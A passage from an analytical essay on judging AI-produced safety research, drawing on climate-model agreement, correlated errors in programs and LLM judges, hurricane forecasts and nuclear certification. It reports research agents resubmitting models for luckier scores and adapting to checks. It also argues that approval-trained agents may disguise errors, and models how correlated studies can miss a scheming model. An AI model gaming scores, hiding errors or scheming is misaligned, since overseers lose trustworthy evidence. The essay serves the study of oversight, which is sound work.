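A second study in August 2026, involving two of the same researchers, closed many of these gaps. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures of small language models, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, inventing claims and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

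The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks per failure, but not the questions. They submitted a trained model, which a separate program tested. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean (the *k*th root of the product of *k* numbers), so an agent could not win by fitting its method to one benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

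The data for another benchmark was stored under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. For all ten failures, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark.

Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method and its reasons. The system froze the text and attached it to the result. One AI monitor looked for banned data in the code, and another rejected any method whose code differed materially from the description. This kept an agent from inventing a new rationale after seeing the score, though it could still choose a bad method.

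Chen and colleagues also ran selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. They then used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents situations and talks to the model under test, and an AI judge scores the model's behaviour. The methods did better than the untrained model for almost every type of failure and conversation length. Petri was the cleanest test of the selected methods because the researchers hadn't used its scores to select any of them, whereas they had used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading ones.

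Another experiment showed why several benchmarks were needed. One team of agents saw only one benchmark for prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark, and on a third the training did harm, widening the gap by 11.9%. Three larger teams each worked on a single benchmark for refusing harmful requests. All three raised their scores on their own benchmarks, but their winning methods produced an average change close to zero on the tests the teams had not seen.

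The safeguards address different faults, and each leaves something open.

| Fault | Safeguard | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky winner | A new test that plays no part in the choice | Repeated use turns it into a tuning target |
| A trick that fits one benchmark | Several benchmarks and a hidden one | Weaknesses that all the benchmarks share |
| Answers leaking through the scores | Submission of a trained model, with test data out of reach | Flaws in the scoring program |
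| A rationale invented afterwards | A description frozen before training | Freedom to choose which method to report |
| Gains bought with lost abilities | Tests of other abilities | Abilities that nobody tests |
| A method that works only on small models | A trial on larger models | Still larger or differently trained models |

The check on other abilities was fairly weak. On a test of following instructions, the reported method scored below the untrained model for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed, but a drop in all ten cases is hard to attribute to chance. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not prove that nothing changed.

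The last gains in score may also have brought little real improvement. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points in the ranking. On a scale where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. An overseer would expect this pattern if the higher scores were partly luck or overtuning, but eight methods are too few to distinguish that from slow but real progress.

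Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 researchers who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every failure, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not see a score and try again, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of about four human ideas per failure would add about one standard deviation of noise to the human score, and picking the best of the agents' attempts would add about 2.6 to theirs. The human results were also averaged over three seeds, which reduces their noise further. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as direct. The researchers might have closed some of the gap with a few rounds of feedback.

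A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and none of them became a reported result. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. Only one flagged method, one of these resubmissions, reached the top three for its failure. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low count is weak evidence about agents that would.

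In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. This is more encouraging than the earlier attempt on Sonnet 4, but the agent had been optimising its score on the Petri audit, which had served as an independent test in the main experiment.

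### When approval is the score

Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks. For hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, developers may have to train agents on people's judgements of their work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this changes which errors survive:

1. Training rewards research that human reviewers approve of.
2. On these tasks, reviewers consistently miss certain kinds of error.
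3. Training therefore discourages the errors that reviewers notice but does little to discourage the rest.
4. So the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers are unlikely to catch.

Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90% of the 80 obvious ones and 10% of the 20 subtle ones, so they miss 26. If training then removes the same share of each kind, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain. Reviewers now catch 35% of the errors, down from 74%, but they miss about 17 errors instead of 26. The work has improved, but an overseer who still assumes the old catch rate will trust it too much.

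The outcome is worse if the agent learns to make errors less visible. Suppose 30 of the obvious errors become subtle instead of disappearing. The work then contains 8 obvious and 48 subtle errors, and reviewers miss 44. The paper looks cleaner to reviewers than before, even though they miss more errors. The argument therefore depends partly on whether training for approval mostly corrects mistakes or mostly disguises them. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure this. They point to convincing but false proofs and oversold results from current models, and accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

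Human researchers also write to please reviewers, and some learn which weaknesses reviewers will overlook. Bowkis and colleagues think the pressure on AI is stronger because training acts directly on the system that produces the research. A researcher may receive a few dozen reviews in a career, but developers can train a model on a very large number of judgements.

AI mistakes may also be unfamiliar, like the file name that revealed a test for scheming, and some may be much harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues note that language models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so test materials written by an agent could inform the model being tested through wording that no human reviewer would think to check. Such an error might take only a minute to fix once somebody knew about it.

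The shortcuts in the weak-to-strong experiment are modest evidence for this worry. Wen and colleagues had tried hard to remove exploitable patterns from their data, and as specialists they were well placed to foresee any that remained. They predicted none of the shortcuts, but understood them once they saw them. A reviewer may therefore do better by examining what an agent did than by working through a list of common human mistakes.

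A mistake in the measure itself can spread further. Researchers chose the measures in both Anthropic experiments. Once agents invent their own measures, any flaw in one will carry over to every method they tune to it.

### Where the comparison with simulations breaks down

A climate modeller would recognize much of what went wrong in the agents' experiments. Tuning to one target can worsen results on others, a known result gradually becomes less useful as a test, and the best of many versions looks better than it is. The remedies would also be familiar, and they work for the same reasons when a computer can score the result.

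Climate modellers cannot tune their models to fit every target. Hourdin and colleagues report that some errors persist through all tuning, such as a false second band of tropical rain that many models produce in the Pacific. The physics limits what the adjustable numbers can do, so modellers can infer from a failure to fit that something is wrong with the model's structure. An AI agent that can rewrite its whole method faces fewer such limits. It can often raise its score in ways unrelated to the intended goal, and people cannot detect this from the score alone.

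Agents also respond to the checks. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment adjusted to new limits and patches while the experiment was running. A finished climate model, by contrast, does not change when a scientist decides to compare it with rainfall records. Its developers might retune it later, but that takes months and they know they are doing it. Extending trust from simulations to AI research requires assuming that the producer's errors are not selected to pass the tests, and the agents' adjustments undermine that assumption. Ordinary training and selection are enough to create this problem, though an agent that deliberately deceived its overseer would make it worse.

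Training an AI on reviewers' approval is like tuning a climate model to a faulty thermometer, because the model fits the thermometer's error along with the climate. Climate scientists can estimate that error by comparing the thermometer with other instruments, and can avoid fitting the model more closely than the readings' accuracy justifies. On a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, the reviewers take the place of the thermometer, and the overseer may have nothing better to compare them with.

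An overseer could at least keep some reviewers' judgements out of training and the choice of methods. Those reviewers would serve as a held-out test for errors that the others missed because of their own particular habits, but they would not help with blind spots that most people share.

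## When agreement between results counts as evidence

Agreement between results can be good evidence if the results could have gone wrong separately. If weather stations, satellites and retreating glaciers all indicate that a region is warming, they are unlikely to all be wrong, because each would have to fail for its own reason. Durán and Formanek count agreement between models among their sources of reliability. But reviewers who share a blind spot will agree about a flawed paper, and research agents that run on the same language model may agree about a flawed conclusion, so the overseer has to work out whether the results were really independent in this way.

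### What makes a result robust

The biologist Richard Levins described this kind of reasoning in 1966. Every model in population biology simplifies nature, so a biologist with only one model cannot tell whether a result comes from nature or from a simplification. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all led to a similar result, he called that result a robust theorem.

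In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurements and experiments. He called something robust if people can detect, measure or derive it by several independent methods. He also warned that robustness can be an illusion when the methods are less independent than they seem. Rerunning one study with a new random seed is a weak test by this standard, because every run uses the same method.

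In 2006, the philosopher Michael Weisberg divided the analysis of models into four steps. Researchers find a prediction that a varied group of models shares, identify the common structure that produces it, work out what that structure corresponds to in the world, and look for conditions under which the prediction fails. For example, many models of predators and prey predict that a poison that kills both will increase the number of prey relative to predators. The common structure is that eating prey lets predators multiply and reduces the number of prey. If a real lake has this structure and nothing else interferes, poison should have the predicted effect there. Biologists still have to show that the lake has this structure, and they can't do so by finding more models that agree.

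### How climate scientists compare models

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research groups run their own climate models through the same experiments. *An evolving CMIP7 and Fast Track in support of future climate assessment* (Dunne et al., 2025) describes the design of the project's seventh phase. CMIP's guidance encourages each group to complete eight baseline experiments. One keeps conditions as they were before industrialisation, another suddenly quadruples the carbon dioxide in the air, and another recreates the historical period. CMIP also asks groups to use standard datasets for outside influences on the climate, so that differences in the output come from the models rather than the inputs.

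Suppose all the models predict that a region will warm by more than 3°C. The argument for believing them runs roughly as follows:

1. All the models predict more than 3°C of warming.
2. The models make different assumptions, so they are unlikely to share an error that would produce this prediction.
3. So if the region were going to warm by less, at least one model would probably have predicted less.
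4. So the region will probably warm by more than 3°C.

The philosopher Wendy Parker, in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), concludes that agreement among today's climate models does not show that their interesting predictions are likely to be true. It would if the group very probably contained at least one model that was right about the prediction. This could be because modellers had built the group to cover every plausible way of representing the climate, or because the group had a good record with similar predictions. Neither condition holds, because the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) takes whatever models the research centres have, and nobody can yet check predictions for the end of the century.

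Parker also asks whether agreement should at least increase scientists' confidence. It should if agreement is much more probable when the prediction is true than when it is false, but models with shared errors may agree in both cases. Agreement might also make the evidence more secure, since if one model turned out to contain a mistake, the others would still support the prediction unless they shared the mistake. Parker's conclusion is only about what agreement adds, and climate scientists have other grounds for many predictions, such as well-tested physics.

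The philosopher Corey Dethier mostly accepts this conclusion but argues that agreement is more informative when only one of the hypotheses can be true, such as whether a region will become wetter or drier. Agreement is a poor guide when the hypotheses overlap. If three models predict 3.1, 3.4 and 3.8°C of warming, they agree that it will exceed 2°C, that it will exceed 3°C and that it will lie between 3 and 4°C, so their agreement does not show which claim they support best. "Scheming" and "not scheming" exclude each other, but an overseer who relies on Dethier's argument still needs studies that do not all share the same errors.

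### Climate models with common ancestors

*What Does It Mean When Climate Models Agree?* (Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton, 2010) found that climate modellers often cited agreement between models as a reason for confidence, although the field had no systematic way to assess how independent the models were. *Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) later found that most models in CMIP's fifth phase had strong ties to their predecessors, and that some had also exchanged ideas and code with other models.

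*Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* (Stanley, 2023) describes a larger genealogy that sorts 167 models into 12 main families. Models in the same family tend to give similar estimates of important climate properties. Kuma and colleagues (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, therefore propose weighting results by family or by shared code. A research centre would then gain little extra influence by contributing five versions of one program.

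*On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) measured how similar climate models' errors are. It compared 24 models with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover, from 1979 to 1999, and mapped each model's errors. For rainfall, the correlation between a model's error map and the average error map of all the models ranged from 0.52 for the least typical model to 0.81 for the most typical.

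They then removed this common error and estimated how many independent models would show as much variety as remained. Two methods gave about 7.5 and 9. With the common error included, one of the methods gave only 3 to 4. The smaller estimate matters more to someone who fears that all the models are wrong in the same way, because the larger estimates exclude the error the models share. The estimates also varied widely from one quantity to another. A 25th model would have added only 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent.

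### The effective number of results

A simple formula gives the same kind of estimate. Suppose *n* results have errors with the same variance *σ*², and the errors of every pair have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average error is then

*σ*² (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*.

If the results were independent, it would be *σ*²/*n*. The correlated results are therefore worth as much as

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

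independent ones. Ten results with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*, so no quantity of results with a correlation of 0.5 can be worth more than two independent ones.

| Correlation *ρ* | Value of 10 results | Value of 100 results | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
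| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula is about averages, so it does not give the chance that a majority vote is wrong, or that every result is wrong at once. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also points out that it applies directly to raw errors only if their variances are equal.

### When some climate models ran too hot

For years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) mostly averaged climate models with equal weight. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) explains why the IPCC stopped doing this in its sixth assessment. In the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), 18% of the models had a climate sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous phase. Evidence from past temperatures, ancient climates and physical processes put the very likely range for climate sensitivity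 at 2.2 to 4.9°C.

The IPCC therefore used three studies that weighted models by how well they matched observed warming, and combined these with a simpler model tuned to the latest evidence on sensitivity. The resulting projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the plain average, depending on the scenario. *Climate simulations* (2022), a commentary in Nature, urged other researchers to weight models similarly. For regional projections, researchers could get a similar result by leaving out models whose warming response fell outside the likely range, although this discards 40% of them. The commentary still supported using the hot models to study unlikely but severe outcomes, because a sensitivity above 5°C remains possible.

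Giving each model an equal vote had worked earlier largely because the spread of the models happened to match the other evidence. Scientists noticed that this had changed because they had observations that did not come from the models. They could not have learned this by counting models. An overseer who polls research agents also needs evidence from outside the poll, such as the agents' scores on tests with known answers.

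### Programs written separately that failed together

Some software engineers hoped to make critical programs safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the program from the same specification. The versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority's output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the majority fails on only about three inputs in a million.

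*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more cases and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

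Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and zero if it is at one end, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them.

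About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If testing is the cause, reviewing AI-produced research could reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

The experiment used one fairly small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

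Running two versions can still help detect errors. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. The crew did not need to know which program was at fault, because backup procedures allowed a safe landing. An overseer can likewise use disagreement between research agents to decide which results need a closer look, though agreement would not prove that both agents were right.

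### AI agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI agents using 23 language models in five agent systems, and had each model write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million further cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

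Many programs made the same geometry mistake. One condition depends on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but the programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them.

Changing the agent system helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

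Voting did improve reliability. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs in a group share.

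### How often language models make the same mistakes

Developers often use a panel of language models to judge other models' work, hoping that the judges' errors will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a judge had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

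The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and ideal accuracy.

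Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But on a separate task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was also equivalent to only two independent judges, although it was right about 93% of the time.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that, on some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer and for more accurate models, so better models may make fewer mistakes but share more of them. This may be partly because some wrong answers are nearly right, and better models are more likely than weaker ones to choose them.

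In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting often failed to pick out the right answer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. In other research, the correlation among people is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

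Most of these tests used short questions with a few possible answers. They don't show how strongly errors would correlate in long research projects, where agents have more ways to go wrong separately but also more choices they may all make the same way.

### Ten studies and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues argue that an overall safety assessment of the next AI system, which may combine many results, can be badly wrong even if every individual paper states its uncertainty correctly. In their example, ten papers each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how language models behave.

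Suppose the overseer starts with a 20% probability that the model is scheming, which means odds of 1 to 4. Ten studies then each report "safe", and each report is five times as probable for a safe model as for a scheming one. If the studies are independent, the odds of scheming become

(1/4) × (1/5)^10 ≈ 0.000000026,

or about 3 in 100 million.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model cannot tell a test from real use, and that there is a 10% chance this is false. If it is true, the studies work as before. If it is false, every study reports "safe" as often for a scheming model as for a safe one. Suppose also that a safe model would get ten good reports equally often in both cases. Compared with a safe model, a scheming model's chance of getting all ten is then

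0.9 × (1/5)^10 + 0.1 ≈ 0.1

times as large. The odds of scheming become (1/4) × 0.1 = 0.025, which is a probability of about 2.4%. This is almost a million times the figure for independent studies.

| Studies that report "safe" | Probability of scheming if independent | Probability of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 2.4% |
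| 10 | 0.000003% | 2.4% |

After the first three studies, more studies of the same kind add almost no evidence. Testing the assumption would help much more. If an experiment reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the probability of scheming would fall to about 0.25%.

The effective number of results can't replace this calculation. If the overseer treated the ten studies as 1.8 independent ones, they would calculate a probability of scheming of a little over 1%, which is not far off. But if each study favoured "safe" by 100 to 1, this shortcut would give about 0.006%, while the true figure would stay at 2.4% because of the shared assumption. The shortcut relies on an average correlation, which describes how errors usually vary together, but the overseer mainly worries about the unusual case in which all the studies fail.

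Correlations between pairs can miss such cases entirely. Suppose each of three papers has an even chance of being wrong, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of the papers are then independent, but all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if the whole set were independent.

Bowkis and colleagues say that uncertainty is correlated because the agents share weights and training data, the reviewers share biases, and the research reuses methods and concepts. These correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at the same time, and no one could have predicted this from correlations measured on earlier models.

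### Making the evidence more independent

An overseer can use models from several developers. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judges, built from various language models and prompts, on labels for online shopping. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, ten judges from one family would be worth about 1.7 independent ones, and ten from different families about 2.5. The full panel was worth only 2.6 independent judges, but it outperformed every individual judge, whereas the panel on Colombian law did not. Adding a family is therefore worthwhile if its models are good enough, but the gain is modest.

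Using different methods can help more. Suppose five of the ten safety studies observe the model's behaviour and the other five examine its internal workings. Each group depends on a different assumption, and each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being false. The probability of scheming then falls from 2.4% to about 0.25%. The benefit shrinks if one cause could make both assumptions false, such as the model having learned to hide its aims from both kinds of study.

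The overseer should probably assign different methods to the agents instead of hoping they will choose different ones. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a straight-line trend. Knight and Leveson observe that hardware designers look for causes that could make several components fail together and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance for variety.

Some assumptions will still be common to many papers. A Bayesian network can make them explicit in a diagram, with arrows from each assumption to the results that depend on it and probabilities attached. The calculation for the ten studies is a small example, with one assumption linked to all ten reports. Bowkis and colleagues note that experts on safety cases have already proposed such networks. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and a result that depends on ten yes-or-no assumptions may need 1,024 of them.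 The diagram will also leave out any assumption that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well agents combine evidence about correlated events whose outcomes are already known.

The overseer could also rely on fewer papers. An agent might select the most important ones, which would leave fewer correlations to consider, but the overseer would then have to trust the agent's selection. Bowkis and colleagues propose another approach, compactification, in which an agent would replace a large body of research with a few new papers designed to contain as much of its information as possible. The score would be how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone.

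People could check a few such papers carefully, and might notice an assumption they would have missed if they had thousands to read. However, the score measures how well the new papers reproduce the old conclusions, not whether those conclusions are true. If all the original research contains the same mistake, the highest-scoring papers would probably repeat it.

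## From tested cases to the cases that matter

Even if ten studies of an AI model are all correct and independent, they can be a poor guide to the next model. People can gather evidence only from cases they can test, but overseers often have to make decisions about cases that nobody can test. Scientists who use simulations have the same difficulty, and how well they handle it depends largely on how soon they find out whether they were right.

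### Adequate for what?

Wendy Parker, the philosopher who questioned agreement between climate models, thinks people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Oreskes and colleagues had warned against calling a model of nature "validated" and preferred to say that observations partly confirm it. Parker thinks "confirm" can mislead people too. Modellers usually know that some details of their model are false, so matching observations well cannot show that the whole model is true. Someone who thinks it does may trust other outputs that nobody has tested.

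A model can succeed once by luck. Parker therefore distinguishes success in a single instance from adequacy for a type of use. A model is adequate in this second sense if it is very likely to achieve the purpose whenever people use it in that way. One of Parker's examples is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. The model is adequate if forecasters who follow their usual procedure can nearly always use it to tell whether the water will pass a dangerous level at certain places within 48 hours.

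Whether an ocean model is adequate for a purpose depends on its users, their method and the circumstances, as well as on how closely it resembles the sea. A very accurate model may explain nothing to people who cannot understand its equations. A model with large errors may predict well because the errors reliably cancel, or because forecasters correct them afterwards. By the same standard, an unreadable proof that Lean has checked may be adequate for establishing a theorem but not for teaching it.

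The standard requires the evaluator to know the purpose. Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that the standard can work poorly when the people who generate data are separate from the people who use them. The example comes from research on microbes, but the problem may become common in AI research. One agent's result could be used months later in another agent's safety assessment, a purpose that nobody considered when checking the result.

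The best test of a model's adequacy is to try it on a sample of its intended uses. Someone predicting a wind farm's output can compare each day's prediction with the power produced the next day. Testing a model of a nuclear accident this way would require an accident, so Parker suggests that scientists could instead see how well the model predicts the spread of other substances in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model is adequate for an accident at the reactor.

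Engineers similarly distinguish between the conditions in which they validated a model and those in which they intend to use it. Suppose they have compared the simulation of the aluminium plate with experiments at rod speeds of 4 to 6 km per second. A prediction for 5 km per second lies between tested cases, but one for a slow collision lies far outside them. The slow-collision prediction would be wrong because the model leaves out the strength of the metal, and the engineers could not detect this error from the high-speed experiments, however well the simulation matched them.

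A difference in speed is easy to measure, but the new case may also involve another alloy, a thinner plate or a rod that arrives at an angle, and then no single number describes how far it is from the tests. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a 2009 review of how the United States assesses its nuclear weapons, found no clear way to tell how close a new problem is to past experiments, so people have to rely heavily on expert judgement.

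### Hurricanes give an answer within days

Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from past weather data instead of simulating the physics of the atmosphere as conventional models do, and nobody can follow how it turns today's weather into a forecast. The company's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model gives about one more day of warning, so a three-day forecast is now roughly as good as a two-day forecast used to be.

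*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, the model predicted storms' paths better than every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. Its five-day forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. A former branch chief of the center supplied the figures, so forecasters don't have to rely on the company's own claims.

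A further test came in October, when Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

The whole season had 10 named storms in the Atlantic and 20 in the eastern Pacific, according to Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*. Forecasters predict each storm's path many times, but those forecasts share many of the same errors, so the number of storms is a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of forecasts. Only some of the storms lasted long enough to test a five-day forecast. On the other hand, the model beat the official forecasts of storms' paths at most ranges for the second year in a row, and this year's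 conditions were unusual. *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), from the US weather agency NOAA, links the quiet Atlantic and busy Pacific to a very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

The figures also show why a forecast's purpose matters. DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts of storm strength. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm paths very well in 2025, but its strength forecasts were worse than guesses based on the average behaviour of past storms. In August 2026, its developers announced a correction that cut this error to a third when they applied it to the 2025 storms. Those storms had exposed the fault, and new storms will show how well the correction works.

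Someone who has to order an evacuation may need a hurricane forecast to be steady as well as accurate. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest errors, but at first they shifted far more from one update to the next than the official ones. The National Hurricane Center accepts slightly less accuracy to keep its forecasts steadier, because people find steadier forecasts easier to act on.

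This success doesn't extend to every AI model. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) pointed to large differences between them. Forecasters can trust a particular opaque model for a particular type of forecast because they keep a record of its predictions and the outcomes. Overseers can do the same for a research agent's claims that people can soon test, such as a prediction of the next experiment's result.

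### Climate projections have to wait

Climate scientists can test a model on the past, but they use it to learn about a future warmer than anything in the instrumental record. They also run it for several scenarios of future emissions, of which at most one will happen, so nobody can ever test most of these projections directly.

A climate model's match with the past is indirect evidence for its projections. The evidence is stronger when the same processes will control the future climate, and weaker when the match depends on errors that may stop cancelling as the planet warms. Scientists can use physics and evidence from ancient climates to judge which is more likely. They can also check old projections as decades pass, but by then most decisions based on them will have been made.

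The treatment of "hot models", climate models that are too sensitive to carbon dioxide, fits Parker's view. The conference abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) points out that scientists gave these models less weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities, for which the models could still be useful.

Parker also suggests choosing an easier purpose when nobody can show that a model is adequate for a difficult one. A climate model that can't predict warming to within half a degree may still reveal a possibility worth planning for. An overseer could treat some AI safety research the same way. A study that is too weak to show that a model is safe may be good enough to reveal a danger that developers should investigate.

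### Certifying a weapon without exploding it

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, but the directors of its three weapons laboratories must still report every year on whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether testing needs to resume. According to the National Research Council, in 2001 the laboratories began using a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties to help with this assessment. The framework draws on simulations, past nuclear tests, experiments that produce no nuclear explosion, and the judgement of weapons designers.

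Engineers divide the weapon's operation into stages and find the conditions each must meet for the weapon to work. Suppose that some quantity has to reach a threshold of 10, and the best estimate of its actual value is 16. The margin is

*M* = 16 − 10 = 6.

Suppose also that the actual value could be 3 lower than the estimate, and that the threshold could be 1 higher. The total uncertainty is then *U* = 4, and

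*M*/*U* = 6/4 = 1.5.

Even in the worst case within these limits, the quantity reaches 13 and needs to reach only 11.

If the engineers discover that both uncertainties are twice as large as they had estimated, *U* doubles to 8. The best estimate is still 16 and the margin is still 6, but the ratio falls to 0.75. In the worst case the quantity reaches only 10 and needs to reach 12, so the stage could fail. A ratio above 1 means that the stage works throughout the range the engineers consider credible. The laboratories want a ratio well above 1 because their uncertainties are estimates too.

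The National Research Council called the framework "sound and valuable" and encouraged the laboratories to use it more widely, but it also found serious gaps. The laboratories had not identified every critical condition. Their simulations modelled some physical processes crudely or not at all. To make up for missing knowledge, engineers adjusted four numbers in the simulations, called knobs, to match old nuclear tests and other experiments. Even the fastest computers could not run the best models on a fine enough grid, and the laboratories did not estimate the resulting error in practice.

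The Council also found no agreement on whether the uncertainty *U* meant one standard deviation or two. Suppose the difference between the quantity and its threshold is normally distributed around 6. If the uncertainty of 4 is one standard deviation, the chance of failure is about 6.7%. If it is two standard deviations, the chance is about 0.13%. The ratio is 1.5 in both cases, but the risk differs by a factor of about 50.

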